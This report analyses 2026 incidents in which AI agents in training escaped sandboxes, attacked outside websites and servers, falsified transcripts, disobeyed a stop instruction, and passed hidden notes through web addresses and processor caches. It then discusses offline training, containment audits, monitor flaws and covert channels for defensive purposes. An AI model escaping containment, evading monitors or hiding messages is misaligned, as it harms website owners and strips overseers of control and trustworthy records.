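Most of this evidence comes from the companies whose models caused the incidents. Anthropic searched its own transcripts and decided which runs counted, though it planned to give METR access for an outside review. Almost all public information about the September run comes from OpenAI's incident report. Both companies published much that embarrassed them, which makes outright concealment less likely. But they chose what to look for, and each has an interest in how readers divide the blame between a model and a misconfigured machine.

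Hugging Face is the main independent source on the July attack because it investigated its own servers. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. His description fits OpenAI's claim that the agents were trying to get test answers or a better score, and Hugging Face, as the victim, had little reason to describe the agent's behavior favorably.

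METR's investigation is independent in a narrower sense. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. The investigation also didn't cover how well the safeguards or OpenAI's response worked. METR therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which matters most for judging the isolation.

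OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general terms of the investigation. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

The volume of material also made the investigation harder. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. METR found that the model made errors, some of which went unnoticed for some time. Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the falsifications METR found were small and easy to spot. The totals of about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages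 are probably reliable because they come largely from a copy of the message board itself, but claims about why the agents acted as they did warrant more caution.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wants investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. The comparison is reasonable, since an airline doesn't choose which days of a flight record the board may examine.

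The list of incidents is probably also incomplete. On 25 September, OpenAI confirmed that models in training or testing had obtained data from the sites of US federal agencies, among them the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Days earlier, it had disclosed that its models disrupted an Australian government website. The Straits Times reports both incidents but doesn't explain what connection the models used or whether OpenAI intended them to have it.

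## Training and testing models on stored copies of the web

An agent can learn to do web research by searching stored copies of web pages and following the links between them. A developer can save a large number of pages in advance, index them for search, and keep them on machines inside the training site. The agent that got online on 20 September 2026 was training on such pages. OpenAI kept the method and strengthened the isolation around it. On 23 October, it announced that none of its frontier models would have live internet access during training.

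### How an offline web copy works

Suppose an agent has to find out which museums in a city open on Mondays and book a ticket for one. It types a query, and a search engine inside the training site returns results from an index of saved pages. When the agent opens a result, the site's software supplies the saved page instead of contacting the museum. Links on the page work if the pages they lead to are also in the copy.

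Saved pages alone aren't enough for an agent to book the ticket, because the form has to accept a date, check how many places are left and store the booking in case the agent comes back to change it. The developer therefore has to write a simulated booking service or run real booking software with invented customers. Every kind of service that agents are supposed to learn needs something similar, and building these is probably most of the work.

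UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes OpenAI's substitute for the live internet as a combination of cached (saved) copies and simulations. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes the company as calling it "a vast set of indexed and cached web content". Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a billion pages at 100 kilobytes each would take up 100 terabytes, about as much as a large text collection for pretraining.

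A fixed copy has some advantages over the live web. The right answer to a question doesn't change, so the scoring software stays accurate, and two models tested a month apart are given the same pages. Thousands of agents can practise without burdening anyone's website. The developer can also remove pages that contain answers, which it can't do on the internet. OpenAI reports that most cheating in training consists of simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website.

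Missing pages are a bigger problem than they may seem. If the copy contains 95% of the pages that agents want, and a task requires ten of them, the chance that all ten are there is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

With 99% of the pages, it rises to about 90%. The real figures would differ because missing pages tend to cluster and an agent can often find a substitute, but long tasks need a nearly complete copy.

Gaps in the stored copy also affect containment. The agent that first probed Artifactory in May and the one that got online in September both began looking for a way out when they couldn't find what their tasks required. Before training on a task, a developer should therefore confirm that it can be solved using only the copy. Some faulty tasks will still get through, so the agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI is expanding its use of scoring software that rewards a model for recognising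 a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### The layers around the copy

OpenAI's agents still have their tools but now use them on the stored copy of the web. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company's new rule that the limits on an agent's access must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three layers of containment. A sandbox restricts what the agent's code can do. A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, separates that code from the physical computer. A network and cloud perimeter around the whole cluster blocks its access to the internet.

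An agent that attacks these layers directly has to break through all three. But in July and September, agents got online through services that their sandboxes were allowed to contact, so they didn't need to escape from a virtual machine. The perimeter is therefore the most important layer for keeping agents off the internet, and how well it works depends on which services it lets sandboxes contact.

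OpenAI also now allows communication only between agents that have permission. Most of its training and test settings are meant to keep agents apart, but in some it gives them a tool for delegating work to each other. OpenAI believes that agents without the tool began contacting each other because they had generalised from training in which cooperation was allowed. If so, a developer that teaches agents to work in teams should expect some of them to look for teammates when they are supposed to work alone.

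Agents could communicate through the offline web copy because many of them use it. Agents shouldn't be able to write to anything they share, and simulated services should be reset after each task. Otherwise, one agent could leave a message in a museum's booking form and another could read it.

### Why this is less than an air gap

Business Standard reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cut the number of connections through which a model might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who or what is asking for access). OpenAI's red-teaming agents later found weaknesses in almost all of these services, and the company responded with software patches and tighter network restrictions.

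A one-way data diode pointing outward could carry the metrics and logs, but authentication needs a two-way link because each request has to get a reply. A developer that wants a real air gap would have to run its own identity service inside the site and update the list of authorised people there.

In November, OpenAI said its perimeter cuts "the entire cluster off from the internet". That could mean the company has closed the remaining connections, or only that the cluster has no general internet access. Without a public list of what still crosses the perimeter, outsiders should treat the site as restricted rather than air-gapped.

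### OpenAI's pauses and restart

OpenAI arrived at this design in stages, and stopped some of its work at each one.

| Date in 2026 | What stopped or resumed | What changed in the isolation |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | Frontier-model inference stopped in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet; limited code execution returned fairly quickly | OpenAI cut outgoing traffic from its research sandboxes |
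| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release had stopped for two weeks; the largest planned run was still on hold | Stronger sandboxes for untrusted code; fewer shared services and standing privileges |
| From 20 September | Training, testing and other tool use by the most capable models stopped | OpenAI repaired the filter and attacked its own environments to find other gaps |
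| 1 October | Frontier reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed | Intensive red-teaming became part of the safety case for frontier training and testing |
| 23 October | Training continued | OpenAI announced that frontier models train without live internet access |

The August rules were strictest for Astra, for models specialising in cybersecurity and for any other hacking-related work. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the new environments first. This was sensible because a long pause in that research would have made the other work riskier to resume. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research but gave no figures.

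Another August rule says that breaking into one workload or one supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet. In the September run, a single misconfigured filter was enough to allow internet access. OpenAI had only started to implement the rules in August, so that run may not have had all the new controls. A developer that writes such a rule still has to test each run against it before the run starts.

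The September pause lasted 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of their environments, and that it fixed the flaws they found. Eleven days would be very little time to build an isolated training environment from scratch, but it was probably enough because OpenAI already had the web copy and had spent two months strengthening the sandboxes.

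OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access". Campbell points out that the company didn't explain what those improvements would look like. OpenAI can therefore restore access whenever it decides that the safeguards are good enough, and outsiders would have no agreed test for disputing the decision. A firmer condition might require that, in a set number of trials, monitoring stop every escape attempt before the agent contacts anyone outside.

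The policy also covers only part of a model's life. IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, reports that once a model enters internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give it wider internet access and access to Slack, code and internal infrastructure. A model that trained entirely offline may therefore also have access to the company's systems when it first uses the live web. OpenAI requires a safety review before this stage and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It would be safer to let a model use the live web for a period before giving it access to anything valuable inside the company.

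### Anthropic's restriction and other developers

In a narrower step on 9 October, Anthropic expanded its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations (tests of its own models), according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The reported restrictions don't extend to training.

Anthropic acted after widening its review of past incidents beyond hacking tests. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview got an error message from a scientific analysis tool on a university's website, found a flaw in one of the site's scripts and used it to run commands on the server. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before doing so. In another run, a model submitted a police tip containing invented information, which the recipients' system flagged as spam. Anthropic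 judged the real-world impact to be minimal and much less severe than in the incidents it had reported earlier. But these cases suggest that isolating only hacking tests won't solve the problem, because a model can also misuse a website during routine research.

The restriction will last until Anthropic can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, a condition about as open-ended as OpenAI's. Meanwhile, Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. This makes its results harder to compare with other companies', since a model may score differently on stored pages than on the live web.

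Anthropic also updated the tools its models use to access the web to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In the company's tests, the new tools blocked all the reported cases. The engineers already knew about those cases, so the tests don't establish how well the tools would handle unsafe behaviour that no model has tried before.

Other organisations have taken different approaches. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in one of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that the chipmaker Nvidia offered an open-source platform in late September for keeping agents inside their sandboxes. This could help smaller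 developers that can't build their own containment. Campbell says Google's AI has also misbehaved, but doesn't describe how Google trains or tests its models.

### What a stored copy leaves out

A stored copy of the web starts to go out of date immediately. This matters little for learning to search, because an agent can practise on last year's train timetable as well as on today's. It matters more for questions about current events and for websites that often change their layout.

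Some ChatGPT customers can use "offline web search", which answers from OpenAI's saved pages instead of the live web. OpenAI recommends it for stable research, but not for work that needs up-to-the-minute information, guaranteed access to a particular page or evidence good enough for an audit. ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that isn't in the collection, according to the help page that Search Engine Roundtable quotes. OpenAI may use a different collection for training, but any stored copy of the web will lack some pages and recent updates.

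Real services also behave in ways that a simulation may omit. An item sells out between one click and the next, a site sends a code to the user's phone, and people answer emails late or misunderstand them. Some pages contain text meant to trick an agent into following a stranger's instructions, and attackers keep changing their methods. A developer can simulate these behaviors only if it anticipates them.

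Using stored copies of the web harms testing more than training. If Claude Mythos Preview had been working with a saved copy of the university's page, there would have been no server to break into, and Anthropic might not have learned that the model would break into one. A live test can reveal this behaviour, but it may harm somebody else's website. A developer can get some of the same information by putting deliberate flaws into its simulated services and watching which models exploit them. It could then run a small live test on websites whose owners have agreed to take part, with a person watching and ready to stop it.

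### Models that recognise a simulation

A model may notice that it is using a copy because the newest page is months old, many links are dead, and nobody ever replies in an unexpected way. If the model concludes that it is in a test, it may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes a good result weaker evidence of how it behaves outside the test. It may also behave worse because it thinks its actions can't hurt anyone, and then it looks more dangerous than it is.

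The training guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking a model on that basis. This is worth doing, but the easiest way to track recognition is to read the model's written reasoning, which would miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

The opposite mistake, treating the real internet as a simulation, may be more dangerous. When Anthropic reviewed the incidents in its hacking tests, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that the models were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The test instructions had described everything as a simulation, which explains part of the problem but not why the models kept believing this despite evidence against it.

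Training entirely on an offline web copy could strengthen this habit. After millions of attempts in which every website was fake and no action did any harm, a model might treat a real bank's website as another exercise. No published experiment has tested this, and a model that learned good habits in simulation might keep them. But a developer can reduce the risk with little extra work by scoring every action as though the website were real. Under that rule, an agent that breaks into a simulated online shop to finish its task loses the reward.

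### Whether abilities suffer

According to UNN's account of the TechCrunch report, OpenAI has acknowledged that live web access is useful for teaching models to browse, and in October it was still unknown how well a cached copy would compare. No developer has published a direct comparison.

A small model would be enough for a first experiment. A developer could train one copy of it on live pages and another on stored pages, with the same tasks and the same amount of computing, and then test both on websites that neither had seen. Using a weak model would limit the danger of training on live pages. The result might not carry over to frontier models, but it would at least show which skills suffer most from training on stored pages.

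An agent trained on stored copies probably loses little skill at reading, searching and comparing sources, because it does much the same things with a saved page as with a live one. The loss is likely to be larger for long tasks on services that change as the agent uses them. Developers could make up some of this loss with better simulations, so the result may be partly extra engineering work and only partly weaker models.

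### Bringing in software, data and evaluators

An offline site still needs new material, which can arrive in batches. Pretraining data is the easiest to deliver this way. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and other text, and did all of the processing in-house. A developer with a similar collection could process it on a connected network and carry the finished dataset into the offline site.

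Software packages take more planning because agents may try to install one that nobody has supplied. The person who builds a task can run it once on a connected machine, without a frontier model, and record every package it installs. Staff then inspect those exact versions and bring them in with the task as a single bundle. If an agent later tries to install anything else, the attempt fails and goes on a list for the next delivery.

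To update the offline web copy, someone outside the site can save new pages, scan them with software for text meant to manipulate models, and send them in on a drive. If 1% of a 100-terabyte copy changes each day, the daily delivery is one terabyte.

The list of missing pages needs care because agents can use it to send messages to the outside world. OpenAI found that its agents had passed notes to each other by encoding them in web addresses. An agent could also encode text in the addresses it requests, and a machine that automatically fetched each one would send that text to an outside server. It is safer to send out only the names of websites, have a person approve them, and save each site as a whole.

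Outside evaluators can bring a test in as a file that contains the tasks, any simulated services the tasks need, and the scoring software. The developer's staff scan the file and run the test inside the site, and the scores leave after a review. However, this gives the developer a copy of the test, which it could use to train the next model, and the evaluators have to trust that the staff ran the test properly. The evaluators can avoid both problems by running the test themselves at the site, on a machine the developer can't read, and wiping the machine before they leave.

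Past behaviour is easier to investigate offline because the evidence already exists as files. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the hacking incidents runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred. It also lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. METR could do all of this work at an isolated site with a computer powerful enough to search the transcripts.

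## Checking that the isolation works

Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular all believed that Irregular's hacking tests were offline. Anyone who had tried to load an outside web page from one of the test machines would have found within seconds that it was online. A sincere description of a site can be wrong, so an inspector has to test the connections. Inspectors need much the same evidence whether they belong to the developer's security team, come from an outside evaluator or are carrying out a legally required audit.

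### What an inspector should ask for

| What to ask for | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| A map of every connection | The site has a link that the map leaves out, or a chain of permitted links leads from a sandbox to the internet |
| Proof of the need for each connection | Nobody can say who owns it, or nothing stops working when staff unplug it |
| Tests of outgoing traffic | A single request reaches a machine outside, or more data leaves than the cap allows |
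| An automatic stop, with records of drills | The run continues until someone ends it by hand |
| Records of carried media | A drive has no entry, an entry has no drive, or the contents don't match the record |
| Repeat tests after each change | The latest change is more recent than the latest test |

The map has to follow each service to everything it can reach. A map of OpenAI's sandboxes alone would have listed no internet connection for many tasks, although Artifactory was one link away and the internet was two. Software can search a complete map for such chains. To check whether the map is complete, the inspector compares it with a count of the cables that pass through the walls, the firewall's settings and a week of recorded traffic. The map should include the management network, the power and cooling controls and any link suppliers use for remote maintenance, since the people who run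 AI experiments often don't run these systems.

The developer should name an owner and a purpose for each connection. The most convincing way to show that a connection is needed is to disconnect it for a day and see what stops working.

Tests of outgoing traffic have to start inside the sandbox, with an agent's permissions, on the machines that the run will use. The inspector sets up a receiving machine outside the site, and a program in the sandbox tries to contact it with every kind of traffic the network can carry. The program should first run on a machine that has internet access, because a broken program would also fail to connect.

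In September, an agent used a gap in the service that looks up domain names. A test that only tried to load web pages would have missed it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and now permits lookups only for approved domains and record types. An inspector should switch off one layer at a time, on a copy of the system, to confirm that the other works alone.

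A drill of the automatic stop should take place during a real run, without warning the staff on duty, and measure the time from the forbidden action to the alert and from the alert to the stop. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent ran for more than two hours. A drill might well have revealed the fault. The stop should also trigger if the monitor's signal is lost, because otherwise an agent could disable the monitor and keep running. After the drill, the inspector checks that every agent has stopped and that none has restarted, since training software often restarts interrupted jobs automatically.

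The log of carried media should give each drive's serial number, contents, carrier and present location. At both ends of the journey, staff should also record a cryptographic hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Checking every entry may take too long, but a random sample can be enough. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong entry, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The inspector should also pick up drives around the building and look for their entries in the log, because sampling the log can't reveal a drive that nobody logged.

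A new model counts as a change, even if nobody has touched the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network, which the UK AI Security Institute built with help from SpecterOps, a US security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design. Models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the research systems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so an inspector who had tested the network with Sol would have passed it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, at median costs of $429 and $168.

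The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't mean that these models could take over any well-defended company. The network also had an unintentionally misconfigured router, which let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. Evidently, a network still needs testing after it is built, even if experts have reviewed its design.

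### OpenAI's attacks on its own containment

OpenAI published the results of a much larger test on 23 October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026), teams of agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents on the other side of a barrier. They ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including an unreleased version of Astra for cybersecurity work. OpenAI gave them its infrastructure's source code, details of its configuration, and documents describing possible weaknesses. It also built isolated copies of its research systems for the agents to attack. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens.

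Some tests started from an assumed breach, with the agent already outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of its host machine. They checked whether it could still reach the internet. Such tests are valuable because a strong inner or outer layer can hide weaknesses in the other. If every agent fails to leave its sandbox, for example, the network perimeter is never tested unless an agent starts outside the sandbox.

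The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. They combined these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Almost all the services that OpenAI had kept connected for metrics, logging and authentication had weaknesses, which is the most important result for anyone designing a site. According to Business Standard, each of these weaknesses gave the agents some limited internet access. OpenAI had a legitimate use for each connection, so requiring proof of need would not have removed them. A developer should assume that any connection it keeps is a possible way out until a serious attack on it has failed.

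One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software includes. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in its source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Diario TI reports that the corrected versions came out on 21 October. A site that promptly installed every official release would still have had the flaw for about eight months, so keeping software up to date is not enough to make a connected service safe.

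OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and told the outside developers about the flaws in their software. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no path online that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing.

This claim still allows for easy routes that the monitors would notice and hidden routes that take some effort. An easy route is still dangerous if nobody stops the agent in time. Effort is also a weak barrier, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face persisted for days.

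The claim also depends on the monitors. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July and found several vulnerabilities, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI has since expanded the system. It told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

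CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation in that review sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices on its premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. A developer has good reason to keep the details of an unfixed flaw private. Once it says it has fixed the flaw, the evaluators should be able to return, test the fix and publish the result.

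OpenAI says it now attacks its containment continuously. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Results from the inspector's six checks would belong in such a document, along with the number of escape attempts and how many succeeded from each starting point. A reader would learn much more from these results than from a list of repaired flaws.

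### When the tester and the tested are similar models

A flaw is real whichever model finds it, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Diario TI relays a report that OpenAI's agents found fewer vulnerabilities as the campaign went on. Perhaps few were left, or the agents may have found most of those that models like them can find.

A strong model is a good choice of tester for two reasons. First, OpenAI's agents had source code, teammates and orders to escape. If agents with those advantages fail, a similar model without them will probably fail too. Second, models can outperform human testers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, against 13% for human testers. Those attacks used malicious instructions hidden in emails, websites and files, so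 the figures don't carry over to containment, but they suggest that a test run only by people could miss a lot.

One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to have two teams search separately. Suppose that one finds 40 flaws and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is

30 / 0.6 = 50.

Together, the teams found 46 of an estimated 50 flaws, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams miss flaws independently, but two teams that use the same model will tend to miss the same ones. If the system has another 50 flaws of a kind that this model never recognises, both teams will miss all of them and the estimate will still be 50. One of the teams should therefore use another developer's model or consist of human specialists.

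If n independent escape attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the chance of any escape is below 5% in a run with 20,000 agents, a developer would need about 1.2 million attempts, all of them failures. Fewer may be enough in practice, because agents told to escape try much harder than agents doing ordinary work, but it is difficult to say how many fewer.

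An AI tester that resembles the model under test may share its aims. If training has inclined both to seek internet access, the tester might leave out of its report a flaw that could help the model get online. This is speculative, but an inspector can check for this by planting known flaws in the copy of the site and counting how many the tester reports, which also measures the tester's skill.

The copy will contain any flaw in the shared source code, but it may lack a setting that an engineer recently changed by hand on the real system. Testers therefore have to check outgoing traffic on the real site as well.

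Training can also produce a model that is more capable than the tester. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly this can happen. In June 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.5-Cyber to produce just over 24 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. In mid-October, a newer model and a more elaborate process produced 948, for about $1.2 million. Part of the increase probably came from a difference in scale, but a containment test from June would still have been a poor guide to what a model could do in October. On a long training run, the developer should repeat the test attacks as the model improves, using the newest version that can safely serve as the tester.

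### Signals between disconnected machines

In September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when asked about the Hugging Face incident, that he was "not convinced" even an air gap would be enough, because two disconnected computers can communicate through heat. One runs its processor hard, and the other's temperature sensors detect the change. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that wasn't designed for communication.

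Dellinger (2026) replied in the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right* that the danger was remote. He traced Brown's example to *BitWhisper* (Guri, 2015), in which Guri and three colleagues at Ben-Gurion University used heat to send data between ordinary office computers up to 40 centimetres apart, at 1 to 8 bits an hour. Both computers already had the necessary malware. At an AI training site, a misbehaving model could take the place of the malware on the sending machine, but something on the receiving machine would still have to detect the signal.

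Sound carries data faster. *PowerHammer* (2018), a study of another covert channel, cites an experiment in which laptops 19 metres apart exchanged 20 bits a second by inaudible sound, and another in which smartphones did so at up to 30 metres. The computers need speakers and microphones, which are less common in secure workplaces. The SL5 draft bans microphones from the rooms that hold its isolated machines.

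The table compares these rates with a network link of 1 megabit per second, the earlier example of a cap on outgoing data. A typical secret key for unlocking encrypted data is 256 bits long.

| Channel | Distance | Rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, at its fastest | Up to 40 cm | 8 bits an hour | 32 hours | 1 trillion hours, or about 114 million years |
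| Inaudible sound | 19 m | 20 bits a second | 13 seconds | About 12,700 years |
| Capped network link | Any | 1 megabit a second | Less than a millisecond | 93 days |

Heat is too slow a channel for stealing a model's weights. Brown argues more broadly that people underestimate what AI can do, and Dellinger grants that models may improve on the 2015 technique. But even if they made it a thousand times faster, stealing the weights would still take about 114,000 years. That speedup would matter for small secrets such as a key, which would take about two minutes. Even at the original rate, a password or a short command could get across in a day or two. *BeatCoin* (2018) compares covert channels by how quickly they could leak the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and it treats heat as less relevant even for that because it is so slow.

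Distance almost completely prevents computers from signalling to each other through heat, because a few metres away a computer's warmth is lost among the temperature changes caused by air conditioning, sunlight and people. Servers in a rack stand within 40 centimetres of each other, but if all of them are on the isolated network, a signal between them doesn't leave the site. A researcher's desk is more exposed. Guri notes that people who work with air-gapped networks commonly have a separate computer for each network, often side by side. An inspector can check the distance between them with a tape measure, and the simplest remedy is to keep computers connected to outside networks out of the room.

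Distance alone doesn't stop every covert channel. *BeatCoin* cites a method that used the infrared lights of security cameras to communicate over hundreds of metres. Windowless walls block light, and the radio shielding that the SL5 draft requires weakens signals that would pass through an ordinary wall. Removing microphones, cameras and wireless devices takes away most of the equipment that could send or receive the faster signals.

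Dellinger's main complaint was about priorities. On the same podcast, Brown said that monitoring the models' written reasoning would have "immediately" shut down the Hugging Face attack, but that OpenAI hadn't switched this monitoring on. "Immediately" is optimistic, given that OpenAI's staff had an alert in June and let the run continue. But Dellinger is right that a developer should fix such an omission before worrying about exotic channels such as heat. The agents in July didn't need one. METR found more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Brown also said, rightly, that no developer should rely on a single technique.

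### Agents on the same processor

Covert channels are a more serious problem when agents run on the same physical machine. Developers save money by putting many sandboxes on each server, usually in separate virtual machines. These share a processor, so one agent's work can slightly change how fast another's runs. Distance and shielding can't prevent this because the agents are using the same chip.

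OpenAI tested isolation by asking agents in separate virtual machines to exchange invented secrets without a network connection or a shared file. The agents succeeded by using the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Tom's Hardware reports that they also communicated through shared storage, competition for processor time and a store of security certificates in the offline web copy. In most of these tests, OpenAI had pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, so the experiments don't establish that agents would find such channels unprompted. Most of the channels were also slow and hard for models to exploit, but slowness may not protect a developer for long. In 2017, academic researchers built a cache channel between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud that was fast enough to carry a remote login session.

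Monitoring network traffic won't detect this, because it produces none. OpenAI has added checks that look for models trying to coordinate, according to Campbell. Both agents have to take part, so they need a plan, and a monitor that reads their reasoning might notice it. The monitor is less likely to notice if they agree on a signal without writing about it.

The reliable solution is to use separate machines, but this is expensive. If a server normally holds 50 sandboxes, giving each agent its own server would take 50 times as many servers. A developer can limit the cost by separating only the agents that would do harm if they communicated. Two agents that already have permission to work together can share a processor. A model should not share one with the model that monitors it, because they could use a covert channel to collude. A workload with an internet connection should never share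 a machine with an isolated one, since the connected workload could pass on whatever it received. An inspector should therefore ask which workloads run on each physical machine, because a map of network connections won't show this.

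## Serving users without exposing the model's weights

A developer can disconnect a training site, but a model that answers customers has to stay reachable. RAND (2024) concluded that it was "currently not feasible" to protect models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and named three to start with: physical limits on outgoing bandwidth, hardware that runs a model without revealing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

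More than two years later, developers have started on all three, but RAND's judgement still holds. Anthropic's bandwidth limits depend on somebody noticing a theft, and in October 2026 the company was only planning to run inference in isolated environments. The hardware has improved but still has gaps that a state could exploit. The SL5 draft is the most detailed plan since RAND's, but it leaves the problem open because Thiergart and colleagues allow no publicly accessible components on an SL5 network. Developers can still build a public service that stops weaker attackers and slows the strongest.

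### The path of a request

Much of the protection comes from keeping the weights on different machines from those the public connects to. The design below combines RAND's recommendations, ordinary network practice and a scheme from Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025).

A customer's request first reaches a public front end, which checks the customer's login and charges the account. Anyone on the internet can send data to this machine, so it is the one most likely to be compromised. An attacker who takes it over can read customers' conversations, steal their login details and use the model at their expense. The front end doesn't hold the weights, so the attacker would have to get past it to steal them.

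The next machine is a gateway, the only one that can contact the weight servers. RAND suggests that a model in production accept only text and return only its output, which limits what an attacker can do. But the contract is a PDF, and programs that open PDFs and images are complicated enough to have exploitable flaws. The service can open the file on a disposable machine in front of the gateway and pass on only the text.

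An attacker who controls the gateway can switch off its filters and usage limits and send the weight servers inputs that might make them malfunction. If the gateway is an ordinary computer, it can also relay stolen data, much as Artifactory relayed the agents' requests at OpenAI. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore wants this link to pass through specialised chips that can't run arbitrary programs and accept only simple requests to the model.

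The weight servers run the model and reply only to the gateway. They can't open a connection to the internet, look up a domain name or fetch a software package. To search the web, the model writes the query as text, and software on another machine runs it. An attacker who breaks into the weight servers can read or alter the weights, but has to send any copy out through the gateway disguised as answers. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, a skilled thief can leave the original file unchanged, so the developer may never notice the theft.

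A strict cap on outgoing data would help protect the weights, but it is impractical for a popular service. RAND's example cap for SL4 is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. A service that sends out a trillion tokens a day would reach that cap in 18 minutes, so it has to rely more on checking its answers for hidden data.

Engineers also need a way to install software on the weight servers, and an attacker who controls the installation system can bypass the gateway by placing a program right next to the weights. In Anthropic's scheme, the part of the system that handles the weights accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which confirms that several engineers have reviewed the code. RAND adds a waiting period of at least 24 hours for changes to the software that handles the weights. Otherwise, an attacker with access to several employees'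 computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. The wait also delays urgent repairs, so the developer needs a safe way to take a faulty server out of service in the meantime.

### Processors that keep the weights encrypted

An ordinary server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and anyone who controls the server can then read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, which Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes as an isolated region of a machine where the hardware encrypts the memory. The processor generates the encryption keys internally and never releases them, so even the operating system and the administrators can't read what is inside.

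The developer still has to get the weights into this region without revealing them, which takes several steps:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate key server.
2. When a weight server starts up, a security chip measures each piece of software as it loads and combines the measurements into a short fingerprint.
3. The security chip signs the fingerprint and sends it to the key server. This proof is called attestation.
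4. The key server releases the key only if the fingerprint matches software that the developer has approved.
5. The protected region decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts each answer before sending it out.

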